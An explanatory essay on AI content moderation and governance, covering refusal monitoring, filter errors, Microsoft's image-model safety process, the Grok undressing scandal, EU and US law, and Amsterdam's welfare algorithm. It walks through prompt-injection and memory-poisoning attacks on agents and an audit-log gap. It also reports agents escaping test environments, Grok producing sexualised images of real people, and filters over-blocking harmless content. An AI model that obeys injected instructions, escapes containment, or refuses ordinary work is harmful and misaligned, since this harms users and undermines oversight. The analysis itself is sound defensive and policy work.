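The topics a chatbot refuses can change substantially within weeks. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that regularly asks chatbots to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records when they refuse. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for a topic on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages on abortion that it had previously repeated, while Texas legislators were debating a ban on abortion medication. OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion, and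 the researchers could only speculate about the cause.

Such percentages can rest on very few pages, so Dai and colleagues checked some of them by asking GPT-4.1 for the same page 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the scheduled tests, so one request is not enough to establish whether a system blocks a subject.

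These were changes in the models' own behaviour. OpenAI's separate moderation filter, which the researchers tested on the same pages, did not change between public updates. A customer who sees only a refusal may not know whether the model or the filter has changed, and adjusting the filter will not help if the change was in the model.

The filter flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia pages, usually for violence. The flagged text included descriptions of police dramas and an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. OpenAI's policy distinguishes graphic descriptions of violence from neutral ones, but the filter often failed to.

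### Three rules, one verdict

Newer filters that read a written policy should be able to make that kind of distinction. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether language models really follow the rule they are given. They wrote three rules and asked four models to apply each one separately to the same text:

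- The appearance rule forbids text dominated by offensive words.
- The intention rule forbids text whose author supports or encourages harm.
- The demonstration rule forbids text that contains usable instructions for causing harm.

Asking how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the intention rule but not the demonstration rule, because the question contains no instructions. Meta's Llama model judged the question unsafe under both rules. It also applied the demonstration rule to a question about which piracy websites to avoid, apparently because the question mentioned piracy.

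This failure was common. One collection of real conversations with chatbots included messages that broke either the intention rule or the demonstration rule, but not both. The four models judged both rules correctly for between 6% and 17% of these messages. Tossing a coin for each verdict would have got 25% right. The models did better on the other three collections, but their best result for this pair of rules was 53%.

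With the appearance rule, too, most of the models' mistakes were false positives. The models flagged jokes, quotations and mild swearing that the rule allowed. The same models had scored well on the collections' original labels, which combine several kinds of harm into one verdict. So a good score on a standard test doesn't show that a model can apply a customer's particular rule.

The answers treated as correct came from formulas based on another model's ratings of each text, so some may be wrong. In a check of 200 examples, they matched the majority view of five human annotators 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. The four models were general-purpose, and a model trained specifically to read policies might do better. Still, a customer who writes a narrow rule should test it on messages that it allows but another rule would forbid. The history publisher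 in the last section, for example, could check whether a ban on bomb-making instructions also blocks a pupil's question about who bombed Dresden.

### The cost of each mistake

A false positive denies the user an answer or a chance to speak, and it takes up a moderator's time. People who are repeatedly blocked by mistake may stop writing about certain subjects or leave. A false negative leaves someone exposed to abuse or fraud, and in a child-safety filter it can mean that no adult finds out. Determined users can evade filters, so tests on ordinary messages probably understate how much deliberate abuse gets through.

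Changing a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the filter in the opening example gets a higher threshold, which cuts its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% but also reduces the share of harmful messages it catches from 95% to 70%. It now raises 1,699 flags, 41% of them correct. It wrongly flags 8,991 fewer harmless messages but misses 250 more harmful ones, which is about 36 fewer wrong flags for each extra harmful message missed. That might be a good trade if the harmful messages are crude jokes. If they come from adults trying to meet children, the company would do better to keep the lower threshold and pay people to check the flags.

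No threshold removes both kinds of error when the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap, as in the earlier example with ten messages. In Tuzhykov's English gambling cases the scores did not overlap, so a different threshold could have caught the 14.4% of harmful cases that the filter missed without flagging any harmless ones. But those messages were artificial, and the scores of real ones are unlikely to separate so neatly.

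The same group can also suffer from both errors. A filter may block a gay user's posts because they contain the word "gay", but let through a veiled insult aimed at him because it doesn't contain the word. Moving the threshold would reduce one error and worsen the other. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the classifier with better examples or more information about the context.

Hartmann and colleagues suggest telling filters more about who is writing, to whom, and on what subject. The labelling experiment by Sap and colleagues gives this some support, because people judged tweets differently once they knew something about the author. But giving filters this information would require a company to collect or guess facts such as a user's race or sexuality, which many users would reasonably prefer it not to know.

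## How do the three instruments work together on one product?

Researchers usually test filters in isolation. In a product, a filter works alongside the training data, the model, the people who approve the release and the documents that customers read, and a weakness in one leaves more for the others to handle. Microsoft has described step by step how this works for two of its models that generate images from written descriptions, MAI-Image-1, launched in autumn 2025, and MAI-Image-2, launched in spring 2026.

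### From training data to release

The developers began by naming explicit violence, nudity and harm to children as the risks that worried them most. The table combines Microsoft's account of what they did next with its *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026).

| Step | What acted | What it passed on | Result, in Microsoft's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data filters, which removed violent and abusive images | A model with less practice at drawing such things | "Less likely" to learn them |
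| Test of MAI-Image-1 without safety filters | Testers | A baseline for judging the filters | "A limited set" of harmful images |
| Filters switched on | Safety filters for prompts and images | The cases that still got through | "Strong baseline performance" |
| Internal attack prompts | Testers, who then added more filters | A larger set of filters | "A small subset" needed a closer look |
| Public benchmark | The larger set of filters | The few ambiguous cases left | "Additional images" blocked |
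| Child-safety review | Testers, who tightened the threshold | Settings that MAI-Image-2 inherited | "Some false positives" |
| Manual review of MAI-Image-2 | People, who looked at more than 2,000 images | A rating of low risk | "A very small number" potentially harmful |
| Release checkpoints | Assessment teams | Permission to release | No decisions described |
| Publication | Model card | Information for users and customers | Problems "decreased significantly" |

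The only figure in the table is the number of images that people reviewed.

Testing the model without filters shows how much harmful output the filters have to catch. Suppose an unfiltered model draws something harmful for 10% of attack prompts, and the filters miss 5% of those images. Then 0.5% of attacks succeed. If the model failed on half the prompts and the filters missed only 1% of the harmful images, the success rate would also be 0.5%. The two finished products would get the same test result, but the second would be far more dangerous if somebody bypassed the filters.

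The child-safety review dealt with pictures of children that nobody had requested. A prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" doesn't mention children, but the model may draw some anyway. A prompt filter has nothing to detect, so an image filter has to catch any worrying result. Microsoft made its filtering more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures, which is easy to defend when the alternative is a sexualised picture of a child. But Microsoft doesn't report how many harmless pictures it now blocks, so a publisher of children's books can't tell whether the model would suit its books.

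Microsoft reports that the filters on MAI-Image-2 blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. The doubtful images were much milder, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. If none of 2,000 images was exploitative, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 1,500 in a million. The images also came from private benchmarking, and someone who wants abusive pictures will probably try harder than the people who wrote the benchmark prompts.

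Assessment teams reviewed the test results and safeguards at every release checkpoint. Microsoft doesn't say who sat on these teams or whether they ever sent a model back. It also doesn't mention a Sensitive Uses review for either image model, although it held one for its agent Copilot Cowork. A fake nude picture of an actress could cause the kind of psychological injury that triggers such a review. Microsoft may have held one without reporting it.

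MAI-Image-2 then went into products with different safeguards. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, the team added more classifiers and stricter filtering of images involving children. In Bing Image Creator, software checks the user's prompt, adds instructions for the model to be cautious if the request looks risky, and inspects the finished picture. The same request could therefore succeed in one product and fail in the other.

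### What the published card leaves out

Microsoft dated the MAI-Image-2 card 18 March 2026, the day before it released the model, so the first users had a card. The card includes a careful measurement of image quality, for which people chose between pictures from different models. Microsoft turned their choices into Elo scores, a type of rating that comes from chess. MAI-Image-2 scored 1190, give or take 8, against 1093 for its predecessor. With that gap, people would be expected to prefer the newer model's picture about 64% of the time.

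The safety results have no such figures. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems, looked for eight kinds of harm before and after the developers made fixes. Microsoft reports that the number of findings fell significantly and that the remaining ones generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. A significant fall could mean a drop from 200 findings to 100 or from ten to one.

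One reason to withhold the counts is that they depend on how hard the red team tried. Another is that the details could help attackers. Neither reason is strong for a public benchmark, where Microsoft could publish the share of harmful images with and without the filters.

The card also omits the tighter child-safety threshold and the review of 2,000 images. If the filter kept blocking a customer's pictures of birthday parties, she would have to look for the explanation in Microsoft's annual report on responsible AI.

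The cards for later versions contain even less about safety. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2e Model Card*, for a faster variant, refers readers to the MAI-Image-2 card. The *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) describes how the red team worked but not what it found. The *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes its results as "broadly consistent with the prior model version", but the version 2.5 card contains no results to compare them with.

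This gap is serious because versions 2.5 and 2.6 can edit existing pictures, whereas MAI-Image-2 accepted only text. A user can now start from a photograph of a real person, a risk that tests of the earlier models did not need to cover. Neither card mentions that someone might digitally undress a private individual without consent.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok complied and posted the results publicly. One researcher watched Grok's account for 24 hours and estimated that it was producing more than 6,000 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, which cites Bloomberg.

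The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. The group extrapolated from a random sample containing 101 such images, so chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. It also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Neither caveat makes the failure much less serious.

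xAI did have some documents. It had published a model card for Grok 4, though more than a month after releasing the model. Its public safety rules banned sexual images of children but also told Grok to assume that users had good intentions. The AI Transparency Atlas published its high score for xAI in December 2025, the same month the scandal began. A good score for documents about a model offered little protection against an image tool on a social network.

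EU law also required X to assess its own risks every year. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports, even though the chatbot was part of the site. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told The Washington Post for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. The warnings did not prevent what followed. xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

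The filters xAI was running are harder to establish. Grok posted an apology for "a failure in safeguards", which some people took for a company statement. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that Grok had written it at a user's request, and that xAI had acknowledged nothing. A chatbot can produce a plausible explanation of its filters without any information about how they work, so its apology is poor evidence about them. The images are better evidence, because they show that any filters in place let through large numbers of requests to undress real people.

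Grok also had a "Spicy Mode" for more explicit material. Filtering is harder for a company that allows some sexual images than for one that blocks all nudity, because the filter has to distinguish an invented adult from a real woman who never agreed to appear.

### What xAI changed

xAI's first known restriction came on 9 January 2026, when it limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that anyone could still make pictures free of charge in the separate Grok app. This step reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool on X, but it did not stop a subscriber from undressing a neighbour.

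On 14 January xAI announced a block on editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg reported in *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) that this applied to subscribers too, which made it a fixed block. xAI also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*.

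The next day, *Elon Musk's Grok AI under fire for fake explicit images* (Gusain, 2026) said that Grok could reportedly still make and edit pictures much as before. A test so soon after the announcement may have caught an unfinished update. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* covered a report that sexualised deepfakes were still on the service. A filter on new requests does not remove existing pictures. Regulators and courts have since taken up the case, and one British MP has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

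Microsoft looked for failures before release, while xAI made these changes after the pictures had spread. The two cases are still not a fair test of the companies' procedures, because nobody could upload a photograph to MAI-Image-1 or MAI-Image-2. Microsoft's later editing models would be a fairer comparison, but their model cards contain too little about safety to make one.

Microsoft's caution also leads its filters to block harmless content. The *MAI-Image 2.5 contact sheet* from Nate's Image Model Arena reports that, in an informal test of image models, Microsoft's filters blocked a 1950s school dance, a roller disco and advertisements showing people eating burgers. The companion *Grok Imagine contact sheet* reports that Grok refused none of its 40 prompts. One commentator's test can't establish an error rate or, with only harmless prompts, show what a filter misses, but it suggests that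 the false positives Microsoft accepted are common enough for an ordinary user to notice.

### When the product can act

An image model responds to a request with a picture and stops. An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email or a web browser, and may remember what it learned for next time. Its risks depend on the model and also on which tools it can use and which files it can open. A model that can only read a calendar can do little damage, but the same model could do a great deal if it could also send emails and delete files. The customer often chooses the tools after the developer has published the model card.

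Small errors also accumulate. An agent that takes the right action 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time, if its errors are independent. A card that reported 99% accuracy on single questions would mislead a customer about the agent's reliability.

A filter that checks messages one at a time can miss harm that is spread over several steps. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise her unread emails. One of them, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions to find the company's salary file and send it to an outside address. The agent searches for the file, attaches it and writes a polite covering note. A filter for hatred, violence, sexual content and self-harm would not block any of these steps.

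This kind of attack is called prompt injection, because the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent was only supposed to read. Microsoft describes several controls that could interrupt it:

- **Marking outside text.** Software labels the stranger's email as untrusted, so that the model is less likely to obey it.
- **Permissions.** The agent can open only the files that the employee herself can open. If she has no access to the salary file, the attack fails.
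- **A check on planned actions.** Before the agent acts, another program compares its plan with the request. Sending a salary file has nothing to do with summarising emails, so the program can block the action or call for a human review.
- **Approval.** The agent has to show the employee the outgoing message before sending it.
- **Logs.** A record of each step lets investigators find out afterwards which files the agent opened and where it sent them.

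These controls also have weaknesses. Permissions would not help if the employee ran the payroll department, because the agent would have her access. Copilot Cowork skips approval for anything the user has already authorised, so someone who tells it to reply to every customer may never see the replies. After approving 50 harmless messages, people may stop reading what they approve, like the moderator whose queue is full of jokes.

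Approval is unlikely to catch attacks on an assistant's memory. Microsoft's researchers found that attackers can hide instructions in links behind "summarise with AI" buttons, telling an assistant to favour a particular company's products in future. Weeks later, the user might ask which supplier to choose and get a biased answer. The answer would contain nothing offensive, and the assistant would have taken no action that needed approval. Someone would have to inspect what the assistant had stored to find the cause.

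The three instruments still apply here, but they have to cover the whole product. Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, tested its resistance to prompt injection and published an application card for it. The company released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June, which gave the company time to see how people used the agent. In its annual report, Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but it doesn't specify what it was comparing the results with.

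Microsoft has also released a tool called ASSERT that turns a written rule into tests. A reviewer might require that an agent never send a file outside the company without approval. Developers could then test the agent against that rule before release and again whenever its model, tools or memory changed. This would make a review more useful for an agent than a single decision at launch, provided somebody acts on a failed test.

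Logs are only useful if they are complete. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the main audit log, which is meant to record what users and administrators do. A customer who relied on that log alone would have had no record of the access. A separate Microsoft system had recorded the activity. The company searched more than 90 million entries, found no evidence that anyone had harmed its customers this way, and fixed the fault.

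## Which parts of this does the law now require?

Companies began writing model cards, reviewing uses and running safety filters mostly by choice. The law now covers part of all three practices, but unevenly. It requires a lot of documentation from the developers of general-purpose models, though much of it never reaches the public. The EU's compulsory assessments of risky uses will not begin for at least a year, but its newest rules on safeguards took effect on 2 December 2026. None of the laws below requires a company to have a review board.

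| Rule | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Documents about general-purpose models | In force |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | In force, but xAI is challenging it |
| California SB 53 | Safety plans and reports for the most advanced models | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Risk management and impact assessments | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
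| EU AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Safeguards against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | In force |
| EU Code of Practice, NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 | Documentation and risk management | Voluntary |

### What regulators, customers and the public receive

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, gives the developer of a general-purpose model four duties:

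1. Keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request.
2. Give information to companies that build products on the model.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the last of these requires a public document, so a developer can comply with Article 53 without publishing a model card. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the public summary should help copyright holders, among others, exercise their rights.

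The first two duties don't apply to a model if it has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, must still meet both duties. Many of the models on Hugging Face are open or do only one job, so the Act will do little to fill the gaps in the cards there.

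Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the documentation and copyright duties. Meta, which is not on the list, must also show compliance another way.

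Signatories can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who gets each piece of information. The table gives some examples.

| Information | AI Office, on request | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or forbidden uses | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| Number of parameters, a measure of the model's size | To two significant figures | A range | Voluntary |
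| Kinds of training data | Yes | Yes | Compulsory summary |
| Steps to detect bias in the data | Yes | No | Voluntary |
| Energy used in training | Yes | No | Voluntary |

No regulator reads the form unless the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests the information. The Office must give a reason for the request and keep the answers confidential.

The form has no field for test results, so it leaves out the results by group of people that were the main point of the original model card. Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation, so the AI Office could request them separately. A customer can also ask for more information. Under the code's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories should normally answer within 14 days if a company needs the information to understand the model's limitations for its own product. The publisher of the history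 app could ask Google how well Gemini understands pupils who write in their second language. But Google could withhold trade secrets, and the code doesn't clearly oblige it to run a new test.

A school that buys the finished app has no such right, because it isn't building anything on the model. The researchers who score companies on the Transparency Index don't have it either. Google and OpenAI could therefore score zero on the index for basic facts about their models while giving some of the same facts to customers and regulators.

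### Disclosure laws in California and New York

The two American states emphasize publication more. Under AB 2013, developers must publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train generative AI. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who suspects that Grok learned from her drawings. She may learn from a summary which dataset to check and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

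xAI asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing the law against it, and the judge refused. California is defending that decision on appeal, arguing that transparency is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later.

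California's SB 53 comes closer to requiring a model card. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to publish a short report by the time they release a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must state the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in 2025, it broke at most a voluntary promise. If it released a model above the threshold in California today without a card or equivalent report, it would break the law.

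Large developers must also publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. That definition would not cover a model that simply performs badly for older women.

New York's RAISE Act has the same gap. It targets catastrophic harm, whereas most state AI laws concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that most of the late changes brought the act into line with SB 53, though it has its own rules on incidents, ownership and penalties. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier falling on large developers. National Law Review's *New York's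 RAISE Act* (2026) gives the threshold for the heavier tier as $500 million in revenue. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write more detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both laws could still lose their force. Cooley noted in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

### Reviews that the law will require

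The AI Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system will have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system, throughout its use. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

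Systems that reach the market before those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. A bank could buy a credit-scoring tool that went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without the new protections. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption helps companies that have already built systems, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid updating old designs.

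The closest legal equivalent of an ethics review is the fundamental rights impact assessment in *Article 27*, also on the European Commission's site. Suppose a bank wants to use AI to decide who gets a loan. Before it starts, it must describe:

- how the tool fits into its lending process
- how long and how often it will use the tool
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect
- the specific harms they might suffer
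- how staff will oversee the tool
- what the bank will do if the harms occur, including how customers can complain

The bank then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI products. The bank may reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case, and the Omnibus lets it include parts of the assessment it already made under data protection law.

The duty applies only to deployers that are public bodies, private companies providing public services, lenders, or insurers that use AI to price life or health cover. It usually doesn't cover a private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants, even though hiring is a high-risk use.

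| | Legal assessment under Article 27 | Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Certain deployers | Microsoft, under its own policy |
| When | Before the first use, from December 2027 | Before release or a customer's project |
| Who sees the result | The national authority | Microsoft, which publishes selected cases |
| What follows from a bad result | The deployer has to plan for the harms | Reviewers can add conditions or refuse |
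| Who can weaken the rules | Lawmakers | Microsoft |

Article 27 requires the bank to carry out the assessment and notify the authority of the results, but not to wait for approval. A bank that describes serious risks and a plan for handling them may therefore go ahead, whereas Google's Lemonaid committee could vote no. The Act is stricter once a high-risk system is running. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the deployer must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authority if its use may endanger people's health, safety or rights.

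Developers of the most advanced models already have a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. This duty concerns the model, so it would not cover a lender's unfair use of a sensible model.

The Omnibus also removed an obstacle to testing for bias. Data protection law restricts the use of information about people's race, health or sexual orientation, which makes some comparisons between groups difficult. Since July 2026 the Act has allowed developers and deployers of any AI system to use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. They may do so only if other data wouldn't be adequate, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A company could now test whether its filter wrongly blocks more messages from gay users than from straight ones. For most systems,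 though, the new rule doesn't require such tests.

### When a missing filter breaks the law

Until this month, the AI Act did not specifically forbid a company to offer an image tool that undressed people. The Omnibus added two bans, one on AI that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. They cover two kinds of system:

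- those designed to make such material
- those that foreseeably and repeatedly make it, without major technical changes, and lack adequate safeguards

The second kind makes filtering a legal matter. The Omnibus mentions filters as one possible safeguard, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, restricting uses and detecting abuse. A company can choose its own combination, but the safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such material or sufficiently reduce the risk. They must also allow for users who try to get round them. Microsoft's newer image models can edit photographs, and if a regulator asked how often they undress someone, the phrase "decreased significantly" in a model card would be weak evidence.

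The ban is narrow in other ways. It covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it does not cover an edit that puts a colleague in a bikini, although xAI promised in January to block such edits. It does not cover cartoonish bodies either. A user whose tool lacks proper safeguards breaks the ban only by deliberately making the forbidden material.

The Omnibus sets no maximum for either kind of filtering error. A company risks a penalty if too many abusive images get through, but these bans contain no penalty for blocking a children's book illustration or a holiday photograph. Companies therefore have a reason to set a low threshold for blocking. That is probably the right priority for child abuse material, but somebody should also count the harmless pictures that filters block.

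In January 2026, before the new bans, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Regulators also opened an investigation under the EU's data protection law, according to Tech Policy Press. These older laws let them examine how X had handled the risks and people's personal data. Under the Omnibus, supervision of AI inside a very large platform starts with the platform's own risk assessment. X left Grok out of three such assessments, so regulators will need to look beyond what a platform submits.

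### Rules for chatbots

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 243 has required safeguards for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

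A filter's error rate doesn't show whether an operator meets this law's duty to refer people for help. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, some rewritten answers were harmless and relevant but omitted the crisis helplines that were in the originals. An operator in California that used such a system could block every dangerous answer and still fail in that duty. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for a regulator.

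The EU's rules for ordinary chatbots are lighter. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Companies must also label deepfakes, which tells viewers that a picture is artificial but does not protect the person shown. AI-generated content must also carry marks that software can detect, though systems already on sale had until 2 December to add them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to do this.

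### Enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, it cannot do so until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. Under *Article 101* in the Commission's text, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer for breaking the rules or giving misleading answers, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The developer can respond before the decision and challenge it in court afterwards.

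The maximum fine for breaking the bans on abusive images is higher, at €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. The AI Office handles systems, such as an OpenAI chatbot, that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, as well as systems inside very large platforms. National authorities handle most of the rest.

The Commission has started cautiously. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". This makes sense while the rules are new, but the public can't see what a developer concedes in private. The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which called the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160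 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Employees of AI companies can now report violations to the office confidentially. Businesses that build on a model have a separate channel, which they can use if, for example, their supplier won't hand over the documentation.

The first formal cases may concern what models did before release. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to investigate both companies, possibly this month. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is studying the replies. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. If it doesn't, some of the most dangerous failures will fall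 outside the EU's rules because they happened before release.

American states can also sue under their general consumer protection laws. For example, if a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children but the chatbot gives a teenager dangerous medical advice, a state's attorney general could sue the company for misleading its customers.

This kind of claim depends on a difference between what a company says about its product and what the product does, so it can succeed even where no law requires a particular filter. It gives companies a good reason to check what they publish about safety, but it might also lead their lawyers to recommend publishing less or making model cards vaguer, unless another law sets the minimum contents.

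### Voluntary standards

Companies that want a recognised method for managing these risks often use one of two standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that bought a tool for reading X-rays would decide who is responsible for it, work out which patients it could harm, test how well it works for them, and then fix, restrict or abandon it. The framework doesn't set a pass mark, and the institute doesn't certify companies that use it.

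ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, does lead to a certificate. Outside auditors check whether an organisation has policies and procedures for governing its AI. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos compare it to the ISO standard for quality management, which certifies a company's processes without specifying what any product must do. The AI Act instead sets requirements for each system, such as what it must log. The EU has not adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as an official standard for the Act, so a certificate is not enough to show that a high-risk system complies. The start-up where Jarvers worked already had a certificate when its developers worked out what the Act would require of their software.

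## Does following these procedures make a product ethical?

A company can hold an ISO certificate for the way it governs its AI and still sell a product that does no good. A company that calls a product ethical may be making any of three claims:

- The company followed its procedure. It published the model card, held the review and ran the filters.
- The procedure reflects defensible values. Whoever chose the tests, conditions and thresholds can justify them to the people they affect.
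- The product is right to build and use.

A company can prove from its records that it followed a procedure, but it needs a moral argument to defend the values behind the procedure. To defend the product, it needs both a moral argument and evidence of how the product's use affects people.

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire about a product that follows these procedures and is still unethical. An invented company uses an algorithm to find lonely people over 60, then sends drones to collect them and turns them into food. Auditors find that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but only 1.1% of white non-binary people. The engineers gather more data until it selects between 41% and 57% of every group. The drones also start listing the reasons for each decision and allowing ten seconds for an appeal.

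The system now meets the auditors' standards for fairness, accountability and transparency, but it is also much deadlier. The average rate across the 30 groups has risen from 9% to about 50%, while the rate for white cisgender men has not changed. The satire shows that a company can pass its audits with a monstrous product, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary products.

### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

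A real case from Amsterdam is harder to judge. In 2019, the city government began designing Smart Check, a program to flag the welfare applications most likely to contain serious errors. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more mistakes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, left out gender, nationality and age, and sought advice from academics and the consulting firm Deloitte. The project's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists three impact assessments.

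The city defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups. In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, which caseworkers also read. The model increased the number of people flagged and was no better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. The city stopped the pilot that November.

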